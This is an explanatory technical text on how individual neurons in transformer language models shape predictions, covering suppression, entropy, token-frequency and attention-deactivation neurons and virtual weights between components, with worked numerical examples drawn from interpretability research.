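Surprisingly, Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that suppress years activate much more often when the next token is a year. They explain this as a response to contexts in which a year is plausible but not certain.

A made-up example shows how this can improve the model's predictions. Suppose that in some type of sentence the next token is a year 60% of the time, but the earlier layers have given years a combined probability of 80%. A neuron that lowers the logits of all years by about 1 brings this down to 60%. Although the neuron lowers the probability of the correct answer in most of these sentences, the average loss for predicting whether a year comes next falls from 0.78 to 0.67, because the model gives other tokens more probability in the 40% of cases where one of them is correct.

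Now suppose the model gives years a probability of 0.2% when the right figure is 0.1%. Correcting this would reduce the average loss by only 0.0003. Training therefore affects the neuron's behavior much more in contexts where the model gives years a high probability, which are also the contexts where a year often comes next.

So we can't infer a neuron's effect from the texts that activate it. Someone who saw only those texts would probably conclude that a neuron that suppresses years promotes them.

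### Do many neurons combine into one estimate?

GPT-2 has several prediction neurons and several suppression neurons for the same class of tokens, such as years. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence for an "ensemble hypothesis", in which each neuron gives a noisy indication of whether a year comes next, and the sum is more reliable than any one neuron because the errors are partly independent.

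How much this would help depends on how independent the errors are. If n neurons have errors with variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

With 16 neurons and independent errors, the standard deviation falls to a quarter of its original value. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 73%, and adding more neurons could not bring it below 71%. All the neurons in a layer read the same vector, so if an attention head has brought in the wrong information, they may all be wrong together. But they read the vector with different input weights, which should make their errors less alike.

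Gurnee and colleagues list some other possible reasons for duplicate neurons in general. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, may favour spreading a computation over several neurons. Some neurons may be left over from an earlier stage of training. Others may respond to the same common feature but to different rare ones, so they only look like duplicates. Very few of the neurons had nearly identical weights, which Gurnee and colleagues count in favour of this last explanation and of the ensemble hypothesis.

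The ensemble hypothesis is plausible, but this evidence for it is indirect. A stronger test would measure whether the errors are independent, then remove the neurons one at a time and all together to see whether the probabilities of years become less accurate. Neurons other than suppression neurons could also correct an overconfident model. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, by Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, describes entropy neurons and token frequency neurons, which adjust the model's confidence in other ways.

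### In gated MLPs, the same neuron can do both

GELU's negative outputs are small, so a prediction neuron in GPT-2 can do little to suppress its words, although Geva and colleagues sometimes found negative activations among a layer's ten largest outputs. In a gated MLP, a neuron's activation can be large and negative, which reverses its whole logit effect. The logit effect alone therefore shows which words the neuron acts on, but not whether it promotes or suppresses them.

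Gerstner and Schütze (2025) tried to guess the usual sign of a neuron's activation from its weights. If the gate weights and input weights point in similar directions, the two readings should tend to have the same sign, and the activation should usually be positive. If the weights point in opposite directions, the activation should usually be negative. Gerstner and Schütze combined this guess with the skew to classify the neurons of OLMo-7B, an open model with 352,256 neurons, and counted 1,319 prediction neurons and 410 suppression neurons. They also labelled the 1,000 neurons with the highest variance as partition neurons, a number fixed in advance.

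Together these are less than 1% of the model's neurons. As in GPT-2, prediction and suppression neurons were mostly in the final layers. Gerstner and Schütze warn that the guess about the sign is not very reliable, so the totals don't show whether suppression neurons also outnumber prediction neurons at the very end of OLMo-7B.

One neuron in the second-to-last layer promotes the word "when" if its activation is negative and suppresses it if its activation is positive, because its output weights point away from "when". The neuron's gate opens if "when" is absent from the current prediction. The sign of the activation then depends on whether words related to time are present. If they are, the activation is negative and "when" becomes more likely; otherwise, it is positive and "when" becomes even less likely.

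In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) built a tool to look for such cases. They ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and recorded, for every neuron, how often each combination of signs occurred and which texts produced the strongest activations for each combination. One of their examples is a neuron in the last layer whose output weights point towards "again".

| Gate reading | Other reading | Effect on "again" | What comes next in the text |
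|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | lowers it | usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| negative | negative | raises it slightly | often "again", or it would be plausible |
| positive | positive | raises it | no clear pattern |
| negative | positive | lowers it slightly | no clear pattern |

This neuron's gate and input weights are similar, so Gerstner and Schütze expected the two readings to have the same sign, but the combination in the first row accounted for 67.7% of cases. In these cases, the neuron may keep "again" from competing with similar adverbs, as they suggested in their earlier paper.

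The combination in the second row occurred 17.3% of the time, for example in texts containing "once", where the next word was often "again". The gate weights and the input weights both point away from "again", so if "again" is already among the candidates, the gate and input values are both negative. Swish shrinks the gate value but keeps it negative, so multiplying it by the input value gives a weakly positive activation, which raises "again" further. This activation was at most 1.58, whereas the neuron's most extreme activations overall were 3.48 and −5.12. Anyone who looked only at the strongest positive and negative activations would have missed the texts in which the neuron's effect is easiest to understand.

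Evidence also suggests that negative values before the activation function matter for more than a few unusual neurons. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) set these values to zero in a small, selected group of neurons and left positive values unchanged. The models became much worse at grammar tests, while doing the same to many more neurons outside the group left grammar largely intact. This experiment concerns the input to functions such as GELU and Swish, not the sign of a gated neuron's final activation.

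### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

The "again" neuron reads and writes a direction related to the same word. To find out how common this is, Gerstner and Schütze compared the input, gate and output weights of every neuron in 12 models with gated MLPs, from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. They counted two vectors as aligned if their cosine similarity was above 0.5 or below −0.5, and used this to sort the neurons into six classes. The last column gives the numbers for OLMo-7B.

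| Class | Output vs input weights | Output vs gate weights | What the neuron does when the gate is open | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | same direction | aligned | strengthens what it reads | 260 |
| Conditional enrichment | same direction | unrelated | strengthens what it reads, if a separate condition holds | 122,347 |
| Depletion | opposite | aligned | weakens what it reads | 847 |
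| Conditional depletion | opposite | unrelated | weakens what it reads, if a separate condition holds | 12,483 |
| Proportional change | unrelated | aligned | adds or subtracts the gate's direction, depending on the other reading | 23,942 |
| Orthogonal output | unrelated | unrelated | writes a direction that it doesn't read | 192,377 |

For example, one enrichment neuron promotes "review" when the stream already points towards "review". It activated most strongly on the line break after an e-book description, where a review often follows. A conditional enrichment neuron does something similar for "well", and activated most strongly on "Oh" just before ", well".

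A depletion neuron can promote a word, because depletion describes the neuron's output relative to its input, while suppression describes it relative to the vocabulary. One conditional depletion neuron reads the direction opposite to "these", together with words such as "today" and "nowadays". It promotes "these" by weakening that opposite direction. Promoting "these" makes sense here because "these days" could come next.

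In the "well" neuron, the gate and input weights are fairly different, but both respond to the same word. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. For example, the two-dimensional vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but both have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). A neuron that uses (1, 0) for both its gate and input weights has a large positive activation for inputs in half of the plane. Using (0, 1) for one of them shrinks that region to a quarter, so the neuron can respond more precisely. The gate and input weights were close to perpendicular in most neurons, which would allow double checking, although the angle alone doesn't show that both respond to the same thing.

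In all 12 models, the typical neuron's input and output weights pointed in somewhat similar directions in the early-middle layers and in somewhat opposite directions at the end. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons wrote to a direction that they also read, rising to half in layers 7 to 11, and more than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that conditional enrichment neurons add related information about a concept, for example "Dublin" when the stream contains "Ireland", and that the depletion neurons near the end remove information that the prediction no longer needs. Both ideas are based on the weights and a few case studies, and their 2025 paper leaves testing them by removing the neurons to later work.

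In GPT-2, by contrast, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons with opposite input and output weights mainly in the first quarter of the model, and these neurons were active on most inputs. GPT-2 and at least one gated model seem to share the late position of prediction and suppression neurons but differ in how neurons' input weights relate to their output weights.

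## How do some neurons change the model's confidence rather than its choice of word?

Some neurons reduce the model's confidence in its top word without favouring any other word in particular. They increase the magnitude of the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides everything in it by a larger number and the logits move closer together. Researchers call them entropy neurons because they change the entropy of the prediction, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability. Other neurons change the model's confidence by making common words, as a group, more or less likely.

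### A large neuron with almost no logit effect

Gurnee and colleagues found their first entropy neuron by looking for large weights. They trained their models with weight decay, which penalizes large weights, so a neuron that has them probably does something useful enough to offset the penalty. Most of the neurons with the largest weights in their copy of GPT-2 Medium were uninteresting, and many simply activated at the start of a text. The exception was neuron 23.945 (number 945 in layer 23, counting from zero), which had the 15th-largest weights. Its effect on the logits varied less across tokens than that of any other neuron in the model, so it did almost nothing to favor one token over another.

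Neuron 23.945 is in layer 23, the last layer, so no later neuron or attention head uses its output. Gurnee and colleagues fixed its activation at larger and larger values, and did the same to 20 random neurons from the last two layers. For neuron 23.945, the normalisation scale and the entropy of the prediction rose sharply, but the rank of the correct next token hardly changed.

### How a larger stream lowers confidence

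The logit of token t is (vₜ · r) / s, where r is the final stream, s is the normalisation scale and vₜ is the token's row of the unembedding with the gain folded in. Suppose a neuron writes the vector ao, and o is perpendicular to every vₜ. The numerators stay the same, but s changes:

new s² = s² + (2a (o · r) + a²|o|²) / d

Here d is the number of dimensions in the stream and |o| is the length of the output weights. If o is also perpendicular to r, the middle term is zero. The vector the neuron adds must then be about 1.1 times as long as the rest of the stream to multiply s by 1.5. A vector one-fifth as long as the rest of the stream raises s by only 2%, so large weights help a neuron that works this way.

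Suppose three words have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. If s grows by half, the logits become 2.67, 1.33 and 0, and the probabilities become 75%, 20% and 5%. The order stays the same, but the entropy, −Σ p ln p, rises from 0.44 to 0.69. (It would be 0 if one word had all the probability and 1.10 if all three were equally likely.) Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.5 has exactly the same effect.

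In a model with RMSNorm, dividing by a larger s doesn't change the order of the logits. GPT-2's LayerNorm also adds a fixed amount to each logit after the division, and this amount differs between words, so two words that are nearly tied can swap places. Real entropy neurons also have a small direct effect on the logits.

By the same formula, a neuron can also make the model more confident. If the stream already points away from o, the term 2a(o · r) is negative, and a moderate write shrinks the stream. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in layer 22 whose output weights point almost directly away from those of neuron 23.945, with a cosine of −0.886. Raising the layer 22 neuron's activation lowered both the scale and the entropy. In some cases, raising the activation of neuron 23.945 also lowered the entropy, and they concluded that the true mechanism might be more complicated. One possible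 reason is that the stream pointed away from the neuron's output weights in those cases, so the neuron's write partly cancelled it.

### Holding the scale fixed

Setting a neuron to unusually high values shows what it can do, but not what it does on ordinary text. Stolfo and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Small, where they picked six neurons in the last layer with large weights and a low-variance logit effect. They replaced each neuron's activation aᵢ with its average āᵢ, which changes the final stream to

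r′ = r + (āᵢ − aᵢ) oᵢ

They then measured the change in the loss in two ways:

- **Total effect.** Normalise r′ with its own scale, compute the new loss, and average the absolute change over many tokens.
- **Direct effect.** Do the same, but divide r′ by the scale from the original run.

A last-layer neuron can affect the output only by changing the logits directly or by changing the scale, so any difference between its total and direct effects must come from the scale. Stolfo and colleagues summarise this difference as 1 − direct effect / total effect. Both effects are averages of absolute changes, so the result is not strictly the percentage that comes through the scale, and it can be negative if the two routes work against each other.

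The six entropy neurons were compared with 100 random neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text. For the random neurons, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of it. Direct logit attribution, which holds the scale fixed, would miss most of these neurons' effect.

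Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages. This raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in their fine-tuned version, where constants replace the varying divisors. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened the neurons' effect, though not completely, so the constant divisors may not account for the whole reduction.

The version with constant divisors was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 in the original. Baroni and colleagues doubt that the loss of the entropy neurons fully explains this overconfidence, because the other layers also had to adapt to a stream whose size was no longer controlled.

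### Directions that the unembedding nearly ignores

This mechanism works only if some directions in the residual stream hardly affect the logits. It isn't obvious that any exist, because GPT-2 Small's unembedding maps 768 numbers to 50,257 logits, so every direction could noticeably affect them.

Stolfo and colleagues looked for such directions with a singular value decomposition. This gives 768 perpendicular directions in the stream, each with a singular value that measures how much the logits change overall when the stream moves one unit in that direction. The values drop sharply to almost zero at around the 755th direction, so they call the last dozen or so directions an effective null space. In a true null space, the logits would not change at all.

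To see how much a neuron uses this space, they calculated

ρ = |part of o in the effective null space| / |o|

If the effective null space has 12 of the 768 dimensions, a random direction would have a ρ of about 0.125. All six entropy neurons wrote almost exclusively to this space. Across the last layer, the neurons with the highest ρ were also those whose effect depended most on the scale.

Dropout may help create this space. It switches off random entries during training, which encourages a model to store information redundantly, and this redundancy leaves some directions unused. Stolfo and colleagues compared two otherwise identical versions of Pythia 160M, one trained with dropout on the residual stream and one without. The version with dropout had lower singular values, and the difference was largest for about the ten smallest. Models trained without dropout may still have entropy neurons.

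### Entropy neurons in other models

Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that write mainly to the effective null space in all seven models they examined, the largest of which was LLaMA2 7B. The scale accounted for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. The researchers suspect that architecture and training explain this difference, but did not test which aspects of them matter.

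Large weights are not essential either. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) searched five models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, for neurons with a high ρ and a low-variance logit effect. In Llama-3-8B, the neurons they found had smaller output weights than the rest of the layer. A neuron with small weights can still write a long vector if its activation is large, but weights alone don't show whether these neurons change the scale much.

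*INTRYGUE* (2026), a paper on estimating a model's uncertainty when it answers from retrieved documents, supports the effect on entropy more directly. It tested three models on a set of questions about short passages. Replacing the activations of 30 entropy neurons with their averages consistently lowered the entropy of the answers. Doing the same to 50 random neurons in the same layer changed it very little.

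### Why lower confidence can reduce the loss

Spreading probability more widely lowers the probability of the model's best guess, but it can still reduce the average loss, as with the neurons that suppress years. The loss is largest when the model gives the correct token almost no chance, so lower confidence reduces it most in those cases. The table shows the loss for each possible outcome in the three-word example.

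| Correct word | Probability before | Probability after | Loss before | Loss after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 86.7% | 75.0% | 0.143 | 0.288 | +0.145 |
| Second choice | 11.7% | 19.8% | 2.143 | 1.621 | −0.522 |
| Third choice | 1.6% | 5.2% | 4.143 | 2.954 | −1.189 |

Whether this helps on average depends on how often the model is right. If the original probabilities were accurate, the average loss would rise from 0.44 to 0.49. But if the three words were correct 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, the loss would fall from 0.94 to 0.82. An entropy neuron is therefore useful if it is active mainly when the model would otherwise be overconfident.

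Stolfo and colleagues saw this trade-off in neuron 11.2378, one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small. They clipped its activation, lowering it to the average whenever it was higher. Without the extra activation, the loss fell slightly on tokens that the model had predicted correctly, but rose a lot on some tokens where its prediction had been confident but wrong. In one example, the neuron was active after the fragment "Mes", where the model wrongly predicted "otherapy". The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B showed the same trade-off.

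### Entropy neurons in repeated text

Repeated text is useful for studying confidence because a model can often predict the next token in a repeated passage with near certainty. Much of this ability comes from induction heads, which are attention heads that look back to an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the logit of the token that followed it. If "Mr. Smith" appeared earlier and the current token is "Mr.", an induction head raises the logit of "Smith".

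Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each repeated immediately. In the second copy, the model's loss and entropy fell sharply, as expected, and four of the six entropy neurons changed their activation substantially. The researchers then clipped each neuron to its average activation from the first copy. For neuron 11.2378, this cut the entropy of the prediction by up to 70%, so the neuron's change in activation had been making the model much less confident. Clipping two of the other neurons raised the entropy slightly.

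The effect was smaller in natural text. In 1,000 passages from the web that contained the same six tokens twice, clipping neuron 11.2378 lowered the entropy by up to 20%. Another neuron, 11.2870, was strongly active only in the first few tokens of a repetition. Lower confidence makes most sense there because, after "Mr. Smith", a second "Mr." could introduce someone else.

To test whether induction heads activate the neurons, Stolfo and colleagues disabled the three strongest ones by making them attend only to the first token of the text, as heads often do when they are inactive. Disabling the top head lowered the average activation of neuron 11.2378 from about 9 to about 4. Disabling either of the others alone had little effect, but disabling all three brought the activation close to its level in the first copy. Disabling comparable heads that were not induction heads made little difference.

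The neuron could be responding to the particular word that an induction head promotes, or to a more general sign that the text is repeating. To test which, the researchers replaced the top head's output with its average over the second copies, which removes most information about specific words. The neuron's activation fell only from 9 to about 8, which suggests that it responds to the more general sign.

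However, adding the same average output in the first copy did not activate the neurons much, so the heads' signal isn't enough by itself. For five of the six neurons, the heads' direct contribution was also small and often in the wrong direction. Stolfo and colleagues think that MLP layers and attention heads between these heads and the neurons convert the signal.

*INTRYGUE* reports a similar link in its models: most entropy neurons were more active when the induction heads were more active.

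### Do entropy neurons affect the answers a model gives?

If entropy neurons make a model less confident in repeated text, they might also make it less likely to copy false statements from a prompt. Tighidet and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can copy "Italy", give the answer it learned in training, or say something else. They replaced the entropy neurons' activations with their averages and counted how often this changed the type of answer.

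It changed in only 0.1% to 1% of prompts, though this was still more than for most of the 100 random sets of neurons they tried in each model. They conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying, but the evidence is mixed. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2% of the prompts that had received some other answer switched to copying, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. But among prompts the model had answered from its training, switches to copying were less common than with random neurons in three of the five models, including Llama-3-8B.

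We would expect small changes from this mechanism, because the models always gave their most likely token and changing the scale mostly leaves that token in first place. Entropy neurons should matter more when a model samples words according to their probabilities.

Entropy neurons also don't seem to explain why chat models differ in confidence from the base models they are built on. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in both, with similar weights and logit effects, and concluded that these neurons cannot account for the difference. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the same neurons could be more or less active after the extra training.

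A model can also state how confident it is, for example by writing that it is 90% sure. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes research on how models produce such statements from research on entropy neurons, which concerns token probabilities.

### Token frequency neurons

When the context gives a model no useful information about the next token, its best prediction is to give each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in text. Moving a prediction towards these frequencies is therefore another way to make it less confident. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that do this in Pythia 410M, which they chose because its training text is public, so they could count the tokens. The less confident the model was, the closer its predictions tended to be to the overall frequencies.

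These neurons work through their logit effect and not through the scale. Let f be the list of every token's log frequency, minus the average of the list. Adding a multiple of f to the logits raises common tokens and lowers rare ones, and subtracting it does the reverse. To find neurons that rely on this direction, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, which changes the logits from z to z′. They then restored only the part of the change that lies along f:

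adjusted logits = z′ + ((z − z′) · f / |f|²) f

If the loss changes much less with the adjusted logits than with z′, most of the neuron's effect is along f. Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small all have such token frequency neurons. In Pythia 1B, these neurons changed the distance between the prediction and the overall frequencies about as much as entropy neurons did, but in GPT-2 Small they changed it considerably less.

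One of the strongest, neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M, moves predictions towards the tokens' overall frequencies when its activation rises. It suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, although one would expect the reverse. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, so moving towards the frequencies means making common tokens less likely.

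Suppose three tokens have overall frequencies of 60%, 30% and 10%, but the model gives them probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%. Subtracting half of each token's log frequency from its logit changes the probabilities to about 85%, 11% and 5%. This suppresses the most common token, making the prediction less confident and closer to the overall frequencies.

The same neuron had the opposite effect on confidence in repeated passages. Clipping it there raised the entropy, so its extra activation had been making the model more confident. The neuron's weights therefore don't determine whether it makes the model more or less confident. The effect may reverse because the correct token in a repeated passage can be a rare one that the model already favours, and suppressing common tokens then removes its main alternatives. Stolfo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

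### Rare-token neurons

A related line of work starts from the tokens that models find hardest to predict. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, replaced the activation of each last-layer neuron with its average and measured the absolute change in the loss on rare tokens. They then ranked the neurons by this effect. Over a wide range of ranks, the effect followed a power law:

log(effect) ≈ −κ log(rank) + β

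In Pythia 410M, the top 1.7% of neurons had larger effects than this line predicts. Liu and colleagues call them rare-token neurons. Some make rare tokens more likely, and others make them less likely. The group was absent early in training and became more distinct as training went on.

In *Distributed Specialization* (2025), the same researchers extended the analysis to more GPT-2 and Pythia models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters. About 1% of last-layer neurons stood out in this way for rare tokens, but no such group appeared for common tokens. They found no sign that particular attention heads serve these neurons, since disabling one influential head affected the neurons no more than disabling a random one.

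The claim that rare-token neurons work together has weaker support. *Emergent Specialization* reports that their activations are clearly similar, with an average cosine of 0.41, but the correlations in its appendix, which covers five models, never exceed about 0.05. *Distributed Specialization* finds that their activations vary along somewhat fewer independent directions than those of random neurons, which suggests modest coordination at most.

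The method also doesn't show how these neurons act. Rare tokens usually have low probabilities, and a change in the normalisation scale affects the loss most when the correct token is unlikely. In the three-word example, dividing the logits by 1.5 changed the loss by 1.19 for the least likely word and by 0.14 for the most likely. An entropy neuron could therefore rank high on this test without responding to rare tokens or promoting them. Repeating the test with the scale held fixed would separate the two kinds of neuron.

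## How does a neuron act through later neurons and attention heads?

Unless a neuron is in the last MLP layer, its output is also an input to later neurons and attention heads, and the resulting changes in their outputs affect the logits too. These indirect effects can outweigh the neuron's direct effect and even reverse it.

### The virtual weight between two neurons

Take a neuron A and a neuron B in a later layer. B multiplies the normalised residual stream by its input weights. The stream contains A's output, so A contributes

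a_A (w_B · o_A) / s

to B's input. Here a_A is A's activation, o_A is A's output weights, w_B is B's input weights with the normalisation's gain folded in, and s is the normalisation scale at the point where B reads the stream. The dot product w_B · o_A is the virtual weight from A to B. Like the logit effect, it is the same for every text.

The formula is the same as for a direct contribution to a logit, except that B's input weights replace the row of the unembedding. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (Knittel and Pfister, 2026) uses it to split a neuron's whole input into terms for the earlier neurons, the attention outputs, the embeddings and the biases, using the value of s from the actual run.

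The virtual weight alone doesn't determine how much B's activation changes, because the scale s differs between texts and layers. Elhage and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to compare paths that pass through different layers.

B's activation function matters too. If B's input would be z without A, and A contributes c, then A changes B's activation by

f(z + c) − f(z)

With ReLU, this equals c if B is active both with and without A, and zero if B is inactive in both cases. With GELU, a small increase in the input has almost no effect when z is very negative, and slightly lowers the activation when z is a little below −0.75. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), a virtual weight describes only the path through the residual stream between two components, not the nonlinear steps inside them.

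### Gated neurons have two incoming virtual weights

A gated neuron B reads the stream twice, with its gate weights g_B and its input weights w_B. It applies Swish or GELU to the first reading and multiplies the result by the second. A therefore has two virtual weights to B, g_B · o_A and w_B · o_A.

Suppose both of B's readings are 1 without A. Swish turns the gate reading into 0.73, so B's activation is 0.73 × 1 = 0.73. Now suppose A adds 1 to the gate reading and subtracts 0.5 from the other reading. Swish turns the new gate reading of 2 into 1.76, so B's activation becomes 1.76 × 0.5 = 0.88, a rise of 0.15. The first change alone would have raised the activation by 1.03, and the second alone would have lowered it by 0.37. These separate effects don't add up to the combined effect because A changes both factors of a product.

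The direction of the effect can also depend on the text. If B's other reading were −1 instead of 1, the same increase in the gate reading would make B's activation more negative.

### A worked example

Suppose neuron A has an activation of 2 and directly lowers a word's logit by 0.2. Its virtual weight to ReLU neuron B is 0.4, and B adds 0.6 to the same logit per unit of activation. To keep the arithmetic simple, we hold every normalisation scale at 1. A then adds 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to B's input. The table shows the result for three texts, each with a different input to B without A's contribution.

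| B's input without A | B's input with A | Change in B's activation | Effect through B | Total effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | +0.8 | +0.48 | +0.28 |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.3 | +0.18 | −0.02 |
| −1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |

In the first text, A raises the word's logit even though its output weights point away from the word. In the last text, B stays off, and only A's direct effect remains. A is the same in all three texts, including its activation.

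As long as B is active with and without A, the effect along the path is the product 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. A longer path has one more factor for each extra neuron, and the effects of separate paths add up. Suppose B's input is 0.5 without A, and a third neuron, C, comes after B and is strongly active. The virtual weights to C are −0.5 from A and 0.25 from B, and C adds 0.3 to the logit per unit of activation.

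| Path | Calculation | Effect on the logit |
|---|---|---|
| A → logit | given | −0.20 |
| A → B → logit | 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 | +0.48 |
| A → C → logit | 2 × (−0.5) × 0.3 | −0.30 |
| A → B → C → logit | 2 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.3 | +0.06 |
| Total | | +0.04 |

This is the path expansion that Elhage and colleagues used for models without MLP layers. They caution that it doesn't carry over fully to models with neurons, because the activation function isn't linear. The products in the table are exact only because B and C each stay on one linear piece of ReLU.

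When a neuron switches on or off, the combined effect of other neurons acting through it may not equal the sum of their separate effects. Suppose A and another neuron, D, each add 0.8 to B's input, which would be −1 without them. Either one alone leaves B inactive, but together they raise its input to 0.6, which adds 0.36 to the logit. There is no single correct way to divide that 0.36 between A and D.

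There are also very many paths. In GPT-2 Medium, a first-layer neuron has 94,208 paths to the logits through one later neuron and about 4.2 billion through two, even without counting attention heads. Anyone tracing paths on a particular prompt therefore has to leave most of them out.

### How strongly are real neurons connected?

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) compared the output weights of each neuron in GPT-2 Small with the input weights of every neuron in the later layers, about 620 million pairs. The measure was the absolute cosine, which is the size of the virtual weight after scaling both vectors to length 1. Wang found 140,927 pairs with an absolute cosine of 0.2 or more, compared with about 14 expected if the directions were random. That is only about one pair in 4,400, and most pairs were close to chance.

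For pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5, the two neurons' activations on ordinary text had a median correlation of 0.31 (ignoring the sign), compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This could be because the first neuron drives the second, or because both respond to the same thing in the text. Some large virtual weights may do nothing useful, as *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* found for other kinds of component.

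Knittel and Pfister took activations into account as well. They ranked everything that feeds into a neuron by

(virtual weight)² × variance of the normalised activation

so a component ranks high if it lines up well with the neuron's input weights and its activation varies a lot. They kept the actual activations of the top-ranked components, along with the embeddings, and replaced all the others with their averages. They did this only in the input of the neuron under study, so nothing else in the model changed.

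The tests covered GPT-2 in four sizes and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small gated model. Keeping 5% of the components was enough to predict fairly well when a neuron would be active. In most layers, more than 90% of the time, the altered input ranked a token where the neuron was active above one where it was inactive. With a random 25% of the components, the figure was 70% to 86%.

Neurons therefore depend on a small share of the components before them, though for a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, 5% is still more than 2,000 components. Many of these are inactive on any given token, and Knittel and Pfister describe their figures as upper bounds, since a better ranking might need fewer components. The selected components came disproportionately from the layers just before the neuron.

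The ranking depended mostly on the virtual weights. Ranking by virtual weight alone was almost as good as using the full formula in three of the GPT-2 models, but adding the variance clearly improved the ranking in GPT-2 Medium and Qwen2.5-0.5B.

Knittel and Pfister then did the same to all neurons in all layers at once, so errors could build up. In the two smallest GPT-2 models, their ranking clearly outperformed one based on variance alone until they kept fewer than about 5% to 10% of the components. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the advantage began to shrink when they kept between 15% and 25%. They point out that the test is harder for a gated model because replacing activations disturbs both of a neuron's readings.

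### How a neuron acts through an attention head

A neuron can affect a later head through its queries, keys or values. At position d, the head gives each position j up to and including d the score

score = (W_Q x_d) · (W_K x_j) / √d_h

where x is the normalised stream at each position, W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key weights, and d_h is the length of the query and key vectors. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one.

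A neuron active at position d adds a multiple of W_Q o to the query there, where o is the neuron's output weight vector. This changes the score of every position j by an amount that depends on the key at j, so the neuron's effect on the scores varies with the text. A neuron active at position j changes the key there, and its effect on the score depends on the query at d. If neurons change both the query and the key, the score also contains the product of the two changes.

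Only differences between attention scores matter, as with logits, so a neuron that raises all of a head's scores by the same amount doesn't change where the head attends.

The value route is simpler. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining two runs of the model: the first records every head's attention weights, and the second uses those recorded weights whatever happens to the queries and keys. With the attention weights fixed, a head just multiplies the stream at each position by its value weights W_V and its output matrix W_O, and adds the results in fixed proportions. Neuron A at one position and neuron B at another then have a virtual weight for each head between them:

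w_B · (W_O W_V o_A)

For example, suppose A has an activation of 2 at "France" in "The capital of France is". A head at "is" gives "France" 60% of its attention, and the virtual weight through this head is 0.5. With the scales again held at 1, A adds 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6 to B's input at "is". Two neurons in a transformer have a separate weight for each head. Elhage and colleagues compare this to convolutional networks, often used for images, in which two neurons have a separate weight for each relative position.

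### Attention deactivation neurons

Some neurons reduce a head's output by changing its queries. This is possible because many heads put most of their attention on the first token, a special marker that opens every text. Elhage and colleagues describe such tokens as a resting position for heads whose queries match no other token. The first token's value vectors are small, so a head that attends mostly to it adds little to the stream.

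Gurnee and colleagues measured this in their copy of GPT-2 Medium. For the median head, the vector that the head carries from the first token is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. Since attention weights sum to one, more attention on the first token leaves less for all the others. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) writes this as a gate. If the first token's value is zero, then

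head output = (1 − weight on first token) × output without the first token

where the second factor is what the head would produce if it shared all its attention among the other tokens.

Suppose a head's scores for the first token and "France" are equal and its other scores are negligible, so these two tokens each get half the attention. If a neuron adds 2 to the first token's score, "France" gets only 12%, and the head's output shrinks to about a quarter of its previous size.

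A neuron with fixed output weights can do this in any text because the first token's key is always the same. Nothing comes before this marker, so the model computes the same vectors for it every time. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes a related reason that such keys are stable. The stream at these tokens has huge values in a few coordinates, so normalisation makes all the other coordinates tiny. The resulting vector is almost the same each time, and so is its key.

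To find neurons that use this mechanism, Gurnee and colleagues calculated a score for each pair of a neuron and a later head:

h = (W_Q o) · k_first

Here k_first is the first token's key, and o is scaled to length 1 to make neurons comparable. A positive h suggests that the neuron increases attention to the first token and so weakens the head's effect. A negative h suggests the reverse. h is only a guide, because it leaves out the keys of all other tokens. A neuron that raised every token's attention score equally could have a high h without changing the head's attention.

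Gurnee and colleagues therefore checked candidates with path ablation, which removes a neuron's output from the input of one chosen component and leaves it in place everywhere else. The highest-scoring neuron in layer 4 for head 0 of layer 5 was neuron 4.3594. They removed its contribution to that head at the current token, using tokens from the second half of each text to avoid the peculiarities of short contexts. When the neuron's activation had been positive, removing it reduced the head's attention to the first token and made the head's output larger, so the neuron had been reducing that output.

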